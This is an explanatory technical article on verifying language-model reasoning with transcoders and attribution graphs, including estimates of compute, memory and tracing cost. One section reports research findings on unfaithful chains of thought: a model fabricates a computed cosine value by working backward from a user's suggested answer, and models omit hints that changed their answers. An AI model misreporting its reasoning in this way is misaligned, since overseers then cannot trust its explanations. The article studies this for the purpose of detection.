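# Verifying Model Reasoning with Transcoders and Attribution Graphs: Cost, Domain Transfer and the Problem of Backtracking

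## Checking a model's reasoning from the inside: the basic ideas

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) is a method for checking whether a step in a language model's reasoning is correct by examining the computation that produced it. Large language models solve many problems by writing out their working, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Each segment of the chain, such as a single calculation, is called a reasoning step, and one wrong step is often enough to make the answer wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRV and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts.

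### One wrong step and three ways to catch it

In one test, the model had to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)). It began correctly with 5+9=14. It should then have added 7 to get 21 and multiplied by 7 to get 147. Instead, it computed 7\*14=98 and then 98+7=105, and gave 105 as its answer.

The arithmetic in the second step is correct, since seven times fourteen is 98. The mistake is that the model multiplied before it had finished the sum inside the brackets. A checker that looked only at whether each equation is true would pass the whole solution. To catch the error, a checker needs to use the original problem and the earlier steps, or find signs of a mistake in the model's internal computation.

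Black-box methods use only a model's output. Some check the meaning of the text. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a system that translates a chain of thought into symbolic statements and tests whether the facts established so far support each new inference. This system would catch the error above if the translation preserved the brackets. Other black-box methods ignore meaning and use the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, on the theory that a model is less confident when it makes a mistake. This takes little compute, but it can miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

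Gray-box methods read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that learns to distinguish the activations of correct reasoning steps from those of incorrect ones. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a more elaborate method, which gives a step-by-step verifier an additional input: a geometric measure of how the model's tokens attend to one another.

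A successful probe does not fully explain a model's reasoning, because it can find information that the model holds but may not use in the expected way. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could recover the carries from a 7-billion-parameter model's activations as it did long addition. Dalton then tried to flip a carry by transplanting activations from a matching problem with the opposite carry. If the model had been using the carry as the probe suggested, only one digit of the answer should have changed. On 64 test pairs, one technique produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model and 1.6% of the time in an earlier version. A second technique never produced it. Dalton does not conclude that the model ignores carries, since the transplants may have been in the wrong place or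 the information may be spread too widely to move.

White-box methods, such as CRV, try to trace the computation itself by identifying which internal components were active and how they contributed to the output. In the trace of 7\*14=98, the researchers found a strongly active component associated with multiplication, and when they switched it off, the model wrote 14+7=21 instead. The three colour names are a little misleading, because gray-box methods also need access to the model's internals. They differ from white-box methods in how they use that access.

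### The parts of a transformer

Llama is a transformer, the design used in most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. It writes its output one token at a time. Llama turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes it through 32 layers.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. So when the model multiplies 7 by 14, attention has to bring information about both numbers to the same token before an MLP can combine them.

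Each of the two blocks reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to the vector rather than overwriting it, so researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the stream at any point is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Tracing depends on being able to separate this sum into its parts. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

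### From neurons to transcoders

An MLP contains thousands of neurons, units that each produce a single number. Tracing a computation from neuron to neuron is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. The usual explanation is superposition. In this explanation, given in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists it as one. Polysemantic neurons make tracing difficult whether or not superposition is the right explanation.

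Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, usually a combination of many neurons, that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people recognise. Features of this kind are "sparse" in that only a small fraction of them are active on any one token. Dunefsky and colleagues found one in GPT-2, an early language model, that responds most strongly to word endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", and so apparently to Polish and similar surnames. Some features are more abstract. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, and found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. It was active on ordinary sums. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, and in a citation of volume 36 of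 a journal, at the point where the model had to predict the year 1995. (The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995.)

Two closely related tools find such features. A sparse autoencoder represents a vector of activations as a combination of a few active features drawn from a very large set, and is trained to reconstruct the original vector from them. A transcoder is built the same way, but it takes in an MLP's input and is trained to produce the MLP's output. If *f* is the autoencoder or transcoder and *x* is its input, the training goal is *f*(*x*) ≈ *x* for the autoencoder and *f*(*x*) ≈ MLP(*x*) for the transcoder.

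This small change makes it much easier to trace how features affect each other. When autoencoder features are on both sides of an MLP, the earlier ones affect the later ones through thousands of neurons whose behaviour depends on the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a Polish-surname feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do. If a transcoder replaces the MLP, the computation runs through the transcoder's features instead of the neurons.

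This extra work did not seem to make transcoder features harder to interpret than autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen features of each kind without knowing which was which, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The sample is small and comes from one layer of one model.

Zhao and colleagues trained one transcoder for each MLP in Llama. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active on a token. They trace the replacement model, which is Llama with every MLP swapped for its transcoder.

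Tracing produces an attribution graph, which maps how the model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the likeliest output tokens, and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, not errors in the reasoning. Each arrow is weighted by how much the first node contributes to the second. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer "Austin", and a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Complete graphs are unreadable because they can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers prune them. Ameisen and colleagues typically discard nine in ten nodes and lose about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Even a complete graph shows only what information attention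 carried from one token to another, not why attention carried that information. It also covers only a single run. A 2025 overview by researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey and Ameisen, compares it to an execution trace, which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### Scoring an error detector

CRV reduces the graph of each reasoning step to a list of measurements, such as the number of active features and the strength of their activations. A classifier, called the error detector, learns to predict from these measurements whether the step is wrong. It gives each step a score, and a higher score means an error is more likely.

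The most common measure of a detector that scores reasoning steps is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect step scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a detector gives two incorrect steps scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and five correct steps scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are ten pairs of an incorrect and a correct step. The step at 0.9 scores higher than all five correct steps and the step at 0.4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is eight out of ten, or 80 on a percentage scale. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect detector gets 100.

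The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR@95) is the share of correct steps that the detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to flag at least 95% of the incorrect steps. In the example, the detector must flag both incorrect steps, which puts the threshold at 0.4. Two of the five correct steps score above 0.4, so the rate is 40%. A lower rate is better, and random scores would give about 95%.

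A rate of 40% is worse than it may sound, because most steps are correct. Only 1.2% of steps are wrong in the arithmetic problems that Zhao and colleagues used, so a detector with this rate would flag about 395 correct steps to find the 12 errors in 1,000 steps. The AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how rare errors are. A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), is high only if a large share of the flagged steps are wrong. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of incorrect steps, which is 1.2% on these problems.

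### Why look inside at all?

A short program can check a written equation such as 7\*14=98 without a transcoder. The case for checking a model's internals is stronger when its written reasoning is a poor guide to what the model did.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. But the attribution graph showed that one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two.

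A chain of thought can also misreport how the model got its answer, even though it comes before the answer and so might seem more reliable than this explanation, which came after. In another of the researchers' examples, the model had to work out five times the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate internally, and the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4. The model's working gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but according to the graph it had divided the suggested answer by five. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the working changed to match.

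These are hand-picked successes, and the same researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Broader evidence that written reasoning omits things comes from models' behaviour rather than from graphs. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight models and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model, so even the best model left it out about one time in ten. These rates are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

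This evidence supports looking inside models in general more than it supports CRV in particular. CRV's detector learns to separate correct steps from incorrect ones, but a step can be correct and still misdescribe how the model reached it, as with 36+59. CRV could judge a step without assuming that the model's text describes its reasoning accurately, and it might give some idea of what went wrong.

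Whether that is worth having outside the laboratory depends on three issues that Zhao and colleagues raise. First, they say CRV needs orders of magnitude more computing resources than black-box and gray-box checks, so a user needs to know how much computation training and running it takes, and what accounts for it. Second, they found that errors in Boolean logic, arithmetic and word problems produce different patterns in the graphs, so a user needs to know what to retrain for a new domain. Third, they deliberately studied a model that works straight through a problem, because search and backtracking can obscure the computation behind a single step. This leaves open what happens when a model abandons one approach and goes back to try another.

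## What it costs to train transcoders

CRV requires training transcoders once for each model and building an attribution graph for every reasoning step. The compute needed for training is easier to estimate. It depends mostly on how many weights the transcoders have and how many tokens they train on.

### The weights in a per-layer transcoder

The transcoder for a single MLP consists of two matrices, an encoder *E* and a decoder *D*. If *x* is the MLP's input for one token, the transcoder computes:

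*a* = TopK(*Ex*)

*ŷ* = *Da*

The encoder has a row for each feature. Multiplying that row by *x* gives a number that is large when *x* contains what the feature responds to. TopK keeps the *k* largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. In CRV *k* is 128, and any of those that are negative also become zero. The result, *a*, is the list of feature activations. The decoder has a column for each feature, and the output *ŷ* is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by the feature's activation.

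Training repeatedly adjusts *E* and *D* to reduce the loss ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the MLP's real output, *y*, and *ŷ*. TopK caps the number of active features in advance. Ameisen and colleagues instead use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and sets its activation to zero below that threshold. JumpReLU doesn't cap the number of active features, so they add a penalty on feature activity to the loss.

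Each transcoder in CRV has an encoder and a decoder with 4,096 × 131,072 weights each (the length of *x* times the number of features), or about 1.07 billion for the pair. The full set for Llama's 32 layers has about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model it helps to explain. The simplest probe that Zhao and colleagues tested against CRV, a logistic regression on a step's average activations, has about 4,100 weights.

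### Features that write to several layers

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It needs a separate decoder column for each of them. For a model with three layers, the equations are:

*ŷ*₁ = *D*₁₁*a*₁

*ŷ*₂ = *D*₁₂*a*₁ + *D*₂₂*a*₂

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Here *a*₁ holds layer 1's feature activations, which that layer's own encoder computes as before, and *D*₁₃ turns them into a contribution to the output of layer 3. The loss sums the squared errors at every layer. Since *a*₁ affects all three outputs, the layers have to be trained together, whereas per-layer transcoders can be trained separately.

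This small example has six decoder matrices, while a per-layer set would have three. In a model with *L* layers, a feature in the first layer has *L* decoder columns, a feature in the second has *L* − 1, and a feature in the last has one. The average is (*L* + 1)/2, so a cross-layer feature has roughly *L*/2 times as many decoder weights as a per-layer feature. Each kind of feature has one encoder row, so in Llama a cross-layer feature would have an average of 17.5 rows and columns in total, compared with two for a per-layer feature. A cross-layer transcoder with as many features as the CRV set, about 4.2 million, would have about 300 billion weights.

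A cross-layer transcoder may need fewer features than a set of per-layer transcoders. The same concept often matters in several layers, and per-layer transcoders tend to learn a separate feature for it in each one, while a single cross-layer feature can cover them all. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on some measures and about as well on others, because they reached a given level of performance with far fewer features.

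That result may not hold for every model, because a deeper model requires a larger saving. In the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues used for much of their work, a cross-layer feature costs about five times as much as a per-layer one. In Llama it would cost nearly nine times as much, so the cross-layer transcoder would break even only if it needed about a ninth as many features. That might be possible, since more layers also mean more duplicates to remove. Zhao and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and did not test cross-layer ones.

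### From weights to GPU-hours

Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 10 billion tokens from RedPajama-V2, a public collection of web text, and went through them four times. They used 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs. They do not say how long this took, but a common rule of thumb gives an estimate. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network computes its output, and in about twice as many operations when training works out how to adjust it. That makes six operations per weight per token:

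6 × 34.4 billion weights × 40 billion tokens ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ operations

Ameisen and colleagues assume that an H100 GPU runs at half its peak speed, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The H200 has the same peak speed, so on that assumption CRV's training would take about 4,600 GPU-hours, or six days on 32 GPUs. This is an estimate rather than a reported figure, and it leaves out the compute needed to run Llama to produce the activations, which would add at most about 8%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took nearly 90 times as many operations as training the transcoders.

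Some of this training may have been unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues report that the loss generally levelled off after about 4,000 steps, with a batch size of 4,096, but they do not say whether the batch size counts tokens or sequences of tokens. If it counts tokens, the loss levelled off after about 16 million tokens, well under a thousandth of the total. If it counts sequences of, say, 1,024 tokens, the loss levelled off after about 17 billion tokens, a little under half the total. The second seems more likely, since the batch on each GPU was only 32. Rarer features may also have still been forming after the loss levelled off.

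The same rule gives operation counts about 5% higher than two estimates that Ameisen and colleagues published for cross-layer transcoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they assume 2 million features in total and 1 billion training tokens, and get 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 H100-hours. The model has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide, so each feature has one encoder row and an average of 13.5 decoder columns of that length. By the rule, this gives 67 billion weights and 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 42 layers and a width of 3,584, they assume 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, and get 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,844 H100-hours. The rule gives 403 billion weights and 7.3 × 10²¹ operations.

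The larger run takes about 18 times as much compute as the smaller one. It uses three times as many tokens and 2.5 times as many features, which accounts for a factor of 7.5. The larger model's width contributes a factor of 1.56 and its extra layers a factor of 1.55, or about 2.4 together. Most of the increase therefore comes from the choice to use more tokens and features, although a larger model probably does need more features.

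### What real runs have taken

In practice, training can run well below half the GPU's peak speed. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports two runs, each on eight H100s. The GPT-2 run took 5 hours and 4 minutes. The Llama 3.2 1B run, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours and 35 minutes, or about 141 GPU-hours. That is nearly seven times the roughly 21 GPU-hours that the six-operations rule gives for the Llama run at half of peak speed.

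If CRV's training was equally inefficient, it took about 40 days on 32 GPUs, rather than six days. The true figure is probably lower, because per-layer transcoders require less communication between GPUs. The Llama 3.2 run was short mainly because it used only 307 million tokens. With the 40 billion tokens used for CRV, it would have lasted more than three months.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance, describes a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, with 32,768 features per layer. In total, it has fewer than a third as many features as the CRV set but nearly three times as many weights. The paper reports that a training step on 8,192 tokens took 0.355 seconds on 128 GPUs. At that speed, training on the full 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours, or 4,900 GPU-hours.

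| Model and type of transcoder | Features, all layers | Weights | Tokens processed | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, per-layer (CRV) | 4.2 million | 34 billion | 40 billion | 4,600 (estimated) |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 2 million | 67 billion | 1 billion | 210 (estimated) |
| Gemma 2 9B, cross-layer | 5 million | 403 billion | 3 billion | 3,844 (estimated) |
| GPT-2, cross-layer | 0.3 million | 1.7 billion | 0.2 billion | 41 (measured) |
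| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 1 million | 20 billion | 0.3 billion | 141 (measured) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, cross-layer | 1.2 million | 94 billion | 3.2 billion | 4,900 (from the time per step) |

Most of these figures cover a single successful run, but researchers usually need more than one attempt. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a total of about 800 hours, including debugging, on B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia GPU.

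### Memory, storage and wasted features

Transcoders take much more memory during training than they do once finished. The usual training method keeps four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, training one of CRV's per-layer transcoders takes about 17 gigabytes, which fits easily in an H200's 141 gigabytes. A cross-layer transcoder with as many features as the whole CRV set would need about 4.8 terabytes, so storing these numbers alone would take at least 35 H200s.

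Developers therefore split a cross-layer transcoder's features across many GPUs. Each GPU computes its own features' contributions to every layer's output, and the GPUs must then exchange and add up these partial outputs before training can continue. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder does the same amount of arithmetic per GPU as a per-layer one but sends L times as much data over the network, where L is the number of layers in the model. In the version that Zhuo and colleagues used as a baseline, communication took 0.22 seconds of each 1.03-second training step.

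Much of the arithmetic is also wasted. Since so few features are active on a token, an ordinary matrix multiplication in one of CRV's decoders multiplies at least 1,023 columns by zero for every column it uses. A sparse kernel avoids this waste because it is a GPU routine that fetches only the active columns. The encoder still has to compute a value for every feature before TopK can pick the largest, but the decoder holds nearly all the weights in a cross-layer transcoder. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that sparse kernels reduce the growth in operations from quadratic to roughly linear in the number of layers.

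The gain is smaller than the share of inactive features suggests, because fetching scattered columns from memory is slow. For a dictionary as large as the one in their Llama run, Draye and colleagues found that their sparse kernel was faster only when fewer than about 100 features were active. They use JumpReLU, which allows more features than that to be active early in training, so their library starts with ordinary multiplication and switches to the sparse kernel later. Zhuo and colleagues fix the number of active features, so they can use a sparse kernel throughout. Their GPUs also exchange only the active features instead of the full partial outputs. Together, these changes made each training step 2.9 times faster.

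Storage is a further limit, since transcoders are trained on the inputs and outputs of the model's MLPs. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each token, or about half a megabyte at two bytes per number. Saving them for CRV's 10 billion tokens would take roughly 5 petabytes. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they did so. Draye and colleagues needed about 20 terabytes for their much smaller run on Llama 3.2 1B. They cut this to around 4 terabytes by storing each number in 8 bits and compressing the result, which introduced a 12.5% error in the stored activations.

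The alternative, which Zhuo and colleagues chose, is to run the model during training and discard the activations after use. Training works better when each batch mixes tokens from many texts, and Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling. So Zhuo and colleagues take at most 512 tokens from each text and put them in a large buffer, from which they draw at random. They still have to run the model on the rest of the text, which wastes computation because the transcoder never trains on it.

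Some features stop activating during training and never recover. These dead features take up memory and computation but contribute nothing. Zhao and colleagues added a loss term that pushes a feature back into use if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. They do not say how many dead features remained.

The choice of activation function can greatly affect the cost of training. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the same transcoder with JumpReLU, 41.2% of its features were dead at the end, compared with 3.2% with their own method, a form of TopK that chooses the most active features across all layers at once. The JumpReLU version also ended with 452 active features per token instead of the intended 360. Developers who need a particular number may have to train several times with different penalties, which multiplies the cost. But Zhuo and colleagues ran this comparison to test their own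 method, and their JumpReLU penalty differed from the one Ameisen and colleagues use, so 41% may not be typical.

These costs limit how large a transcoder researchers can train. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features, which doubles the weights, reduced the unexplained part of the MLPs' outputs by about 11%. They say computing costs kept them from adding more features.

### Using transcoders that others have trained

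Researchers working on a popular open model may not need to train their own transcoders. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of tools for its Gemma 3 models. It includes per-layer transcoders for every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. For each model, McDougall and colleagues trained eight complete sets, which differ in the number of features, the number active at once and whether a direct linear connection runs alongside the features. They then adapted every set to the model's chat version. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so a single set with 262,144 features per layer has about 175 billion weights.

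This still seems to be the largest model with public transcoders at the end of 2026. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the largest of which also had 27 billion parameters.

Public cross-layer transcoders cover smaller models, as the compute needed to train them would suggest. Gemma Scope 2 includes them only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. To save time on these, McDougall and colleagues started from the weights of trained per-layer transcoders, leaving out features that closely matched one already taken from an earlier layer. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* includes one for Gemma 2 2B. The largest model with a public cross-layer transcoder appears to be Qwen3-8B-Base, for which Zhuo and colleagues released one.

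Some other large collections do not help with CRV because they contain sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers many of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a rival collection, reports that Qwen-Scope's autoencoders read only the residual stream, so they cannot take the place of an MLP in a replacement model.

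Reusing suitable transcoders, where they exist, saves a lot of compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies how Qwen3 models plan ahead, using transcoders with 163,840 features per layer that other researchers had already trained. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* used 800 GPU-hours to train its transcoders, but anyone who downloads them can repeat the other experiments on a single GPU. Zhao and colleagues have also released the CRV transcoders, so a group building on their work with Llama 3.1 8B can skip the most compute-intensive part of the preparation.

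Sharing transcoders is limited because each one imitates the MLPs of one particular model. The CRV set is no use for a Qwen model, whose layers compute different things. Training the CRV transcoders further on chat data did not consistently improve them, so one set may serve closely related versions of a model, but a new model family needs a new set. Companies with closed models also have to pay to train their own. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their largest run used about 16 billion tokens.

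### Mixture-of-experts models

All the models in the table above are dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without a proportional increase in the compute needed to run the model.

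A transcoder for a mixture-of-experts layer could imitate the whole layer or a single expert, and neither choice is clearly better. A transcoder for the whole layer would have to reproduce the router's choices as well as the experts' computations, and the graph would not show which expert performed which computation. Training a separate transcoder for each expert would keep that information, but each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens, so its transcoder would need much more text to get the same amount of training.

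No public set of transcoders seems to exist for a mixture-of-experts model, nor does a published estimate of what one would cost. Zhao and colleagues list these models among the cases that CRV has yet to cover. The closest work uses sparse autoencoders. *Qwen-Scope* trained them on mixture-of-experts models with the same procedure as on dense ones, and *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to argue that individual experts have narrow specialities that people can recognise. These results suggest that mixture-of-experts models contain interpretable features, but they do not show that a transcoder could replace the experts.

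Tracing the model's own neurons may avoid much of the training. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a single small matrix per layer to correct the output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, although it reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately. For Llama 3.1 8B, each matrix would have about 17 million weights, compared with 1.07 billion for each CRV transcoder.

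Neurons are worse than transcoder features at capturing fine detail. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to a particular two-word phrase. They found matching transcoder features for 75.6% of the phrases they tried, but matching neurons in dense models for almost none. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases, perhaps because a model with many experts has many more neurons, so each can be more specialized. If that holds for larger models, there could be less reason to pay to train transcoders for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones.

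## What it costs to trace each reasoning step

Once the transcoders are trained, tracing takes more compute than any other part of running CRV. Zhao and colleagues do not report how long a graph takes to build, but they give enough detail for a rough estimate: their settings and the public library they used, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*.

### Building the graph

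After the model writes a step, CRV takes the problem and the solution up to the last token of that step, and traces the model's prediction of the next token. It therefore builds one graph per step, however long the step is.

The library runs the model on this text and records which transcoder features are active on each token, how much each token attends to each earlier one, and the factors by which normalisation rescales a token's vector before each block. It then freezes the attention patterns and rescaling factors at these values, and adds a constant, called an error node, for whatever each transcoder failed to reproduce. With the error nodes included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this text.

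Freezing makes the remaining computation linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions from earlier nodes. Without freezing, one feature's contribution would depend on all the others, and no single number could describe it. But freezing also prevents a graph from explaining attention itself.

The library builds the graph backwards from the output. It selects the most likely next tokens, stopping once it has ten or they cover 95% of the probability. For each token, it runs a backward pass, the procedure used in training to work out how much each part of a network affected the result. One backward pass gives the weight of every arrow into a single target node. The features where those arrows start then become the next targets.

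For a source feature *s* and a target *t*, the weight of the arrow is:

weight(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × (*d*ₛ · *Je*ₜ)

Here *a*ₛ is the source's activation, *d*ₛ is its decoder column and *e*ₜ is the target's encoder row. If the target is an output token, *e*ₜ is the vector the model uses to score that token. The source and target are usually in different layers and often on different tokens, so the matrix *J* carries *e*ₜ back from the target's position to the source's. It adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and attention heads. A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to before the target, and its weight is the sum of these terms.

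Suppose a feature on the token "7" has an activation of 2 and affects a multiplication feature on a later token only through one attention head, with an attention weight of 0.5. If the head turns *d*ₛ into a vector whose dot product with *e*ₜ is 3, the arrow's weight is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. An arrow's weight can also be negative. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its value before TopK.

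Earlier researchers often measured a feature's effect by switching it off and running the model again, which takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of features. Faster approximations exist, but Hanna and colleagues describe them as less accurate. In the frozen model, one backward pass gives exact weights for all the arrows into a node.

### Deciding which nodes matter

An arrow's weight measures only a direct effect, and some features matter mainly through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune their graphs with a measure that counts indirect routes as well. They take the absolute value of every weight, then scale the weights so that those going into each node sum to 1. They put the results in a matrix *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The influence matrix is:

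*B* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

*I* is the identity matrix. *A* contains the routes of one arrow, *A*² those of two, and so on. The series ends because no route can loop back on itself, and the inverse gives the whole sum at once.

Take a graph with a feature X, a later feature Y and an output O. The arrow from X to Y has a weight of 2, the arrow from X to O has a weight of 3, and the arrow from Y to O has a weight of −1. X is Y's only source, so the first weight becomes 1. The two weights into O become 0.75 and 0.25. The influences on the output are then:

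X: 0.75 + (1 × 0.25) = 1

Y: 0.25

Y's negative weight counts as much as a positive one, since a feature that suppresses an answer can be as important as one that supports it. If there are several output tokens, each counts in proportion to its probability.

The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. In the example, X accounts for exactly 80% of the total of 1.25, so the algorithm keeps X and removes Y. It then prunes the arrows similarly, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about one arrow in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. To check the influence measure, they switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and found that influence predicted the effect on the output better than direct weights or activations did.

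Zhao and colleagues also prune at about 80% and take most of CRV's measurements from the pruned graph. Pruning makes a graph easier to analyse, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for tracing, because it happens after the backward passes.

### Counting the backward passes

A complete attribution graph requires a separate backward pass for each active feature, so the compute needed is proportional to the number of active features. In CRV, up to 128 features are active per token in each of 32 layers, or up to 4,096 per token. A 200-token text could have up to 819,200 active features.

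The library avoids tracing every feature by building the graph greedily. After tracing back from the output tokens, it estimates which of the features found so far have the most influence, traces back from those, updates its estimates and repeats until it reaches a limit. Zhao and colleagues set the limit at 4,096 features, which is also the most that can be active on one token. CRV probably reaches this limit on almost every step.

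The library can also handle several targets at once by batching copies of the same text, each with a different target. With batches of 16, CRV needs up to 256 batched backward passes per reasoning step for the features and one more for the output tokens. Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic dataset has 155,434 steps, so tracing all of them takes up to about 40 million batched passes.

These passes are cheaper than the ones in training. They skip the MLPs and the parts of attention that compute the patterns, so in Llama 3.1 8B they go through only about 0.67 billion of the 8 billion weights. Each weight takes part in two operations per token. If the text up to the end of a step has 200 tokens on average, tracing the step takes:

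4,106 targets × 2 × 0.67 billion weights × 200 tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations

An H200 at half its peak speed would need about 2 seconds for this, and about 95 GPU-hours for the whole arithmetic dataset. Running the model and the transcoders' encoders over the same text takes about 1% as many operations, so the backward passes account for nearly all of the computation.

The real figure is probably higher because, for example, the library saves GPU memory by keeping the transcoders' decoders on disk and loading them as needed. But even at a tenth of the assumed speed, tracing the dataset would take about 950 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 4,600 for training the transcoders. Training is therefore likely to take more GPU time than tracing in a research project of this size, though tracing would take more in a service that checks millions of steps.

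### Long chains of thought

Tracing takes more compute as a chain of thought grows, because each backward pass must cover all the text so far. If a model writes 200 steps of 25 tokens each, the text is 5,000 tokens long by the last step, not counting the problem itself.

| Tracing one step | After 200 tokens | After 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Active features, at most | 819,200 | 20.5 million |
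| Batched passes to trace every feature | 51,200 | 1.28 million |
| Batched passes with CRV's limit | 257 | 257 |
| Share of active features traced | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Time at half of peak speed | 2 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Memory to store all the weights found | 13 GB | 336 GB |

Tracing all 200 steps would take about 1.5 GPU-hours, not counting the extra computation for attention on longer texts. It would require about 35,000 times as many operations as writing the chain. The difference in time would be smaller, because generating text one token at a time uses a GPU inefficiently. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the total computation, since there would be twice as many graphs and the average text would be twice as long.

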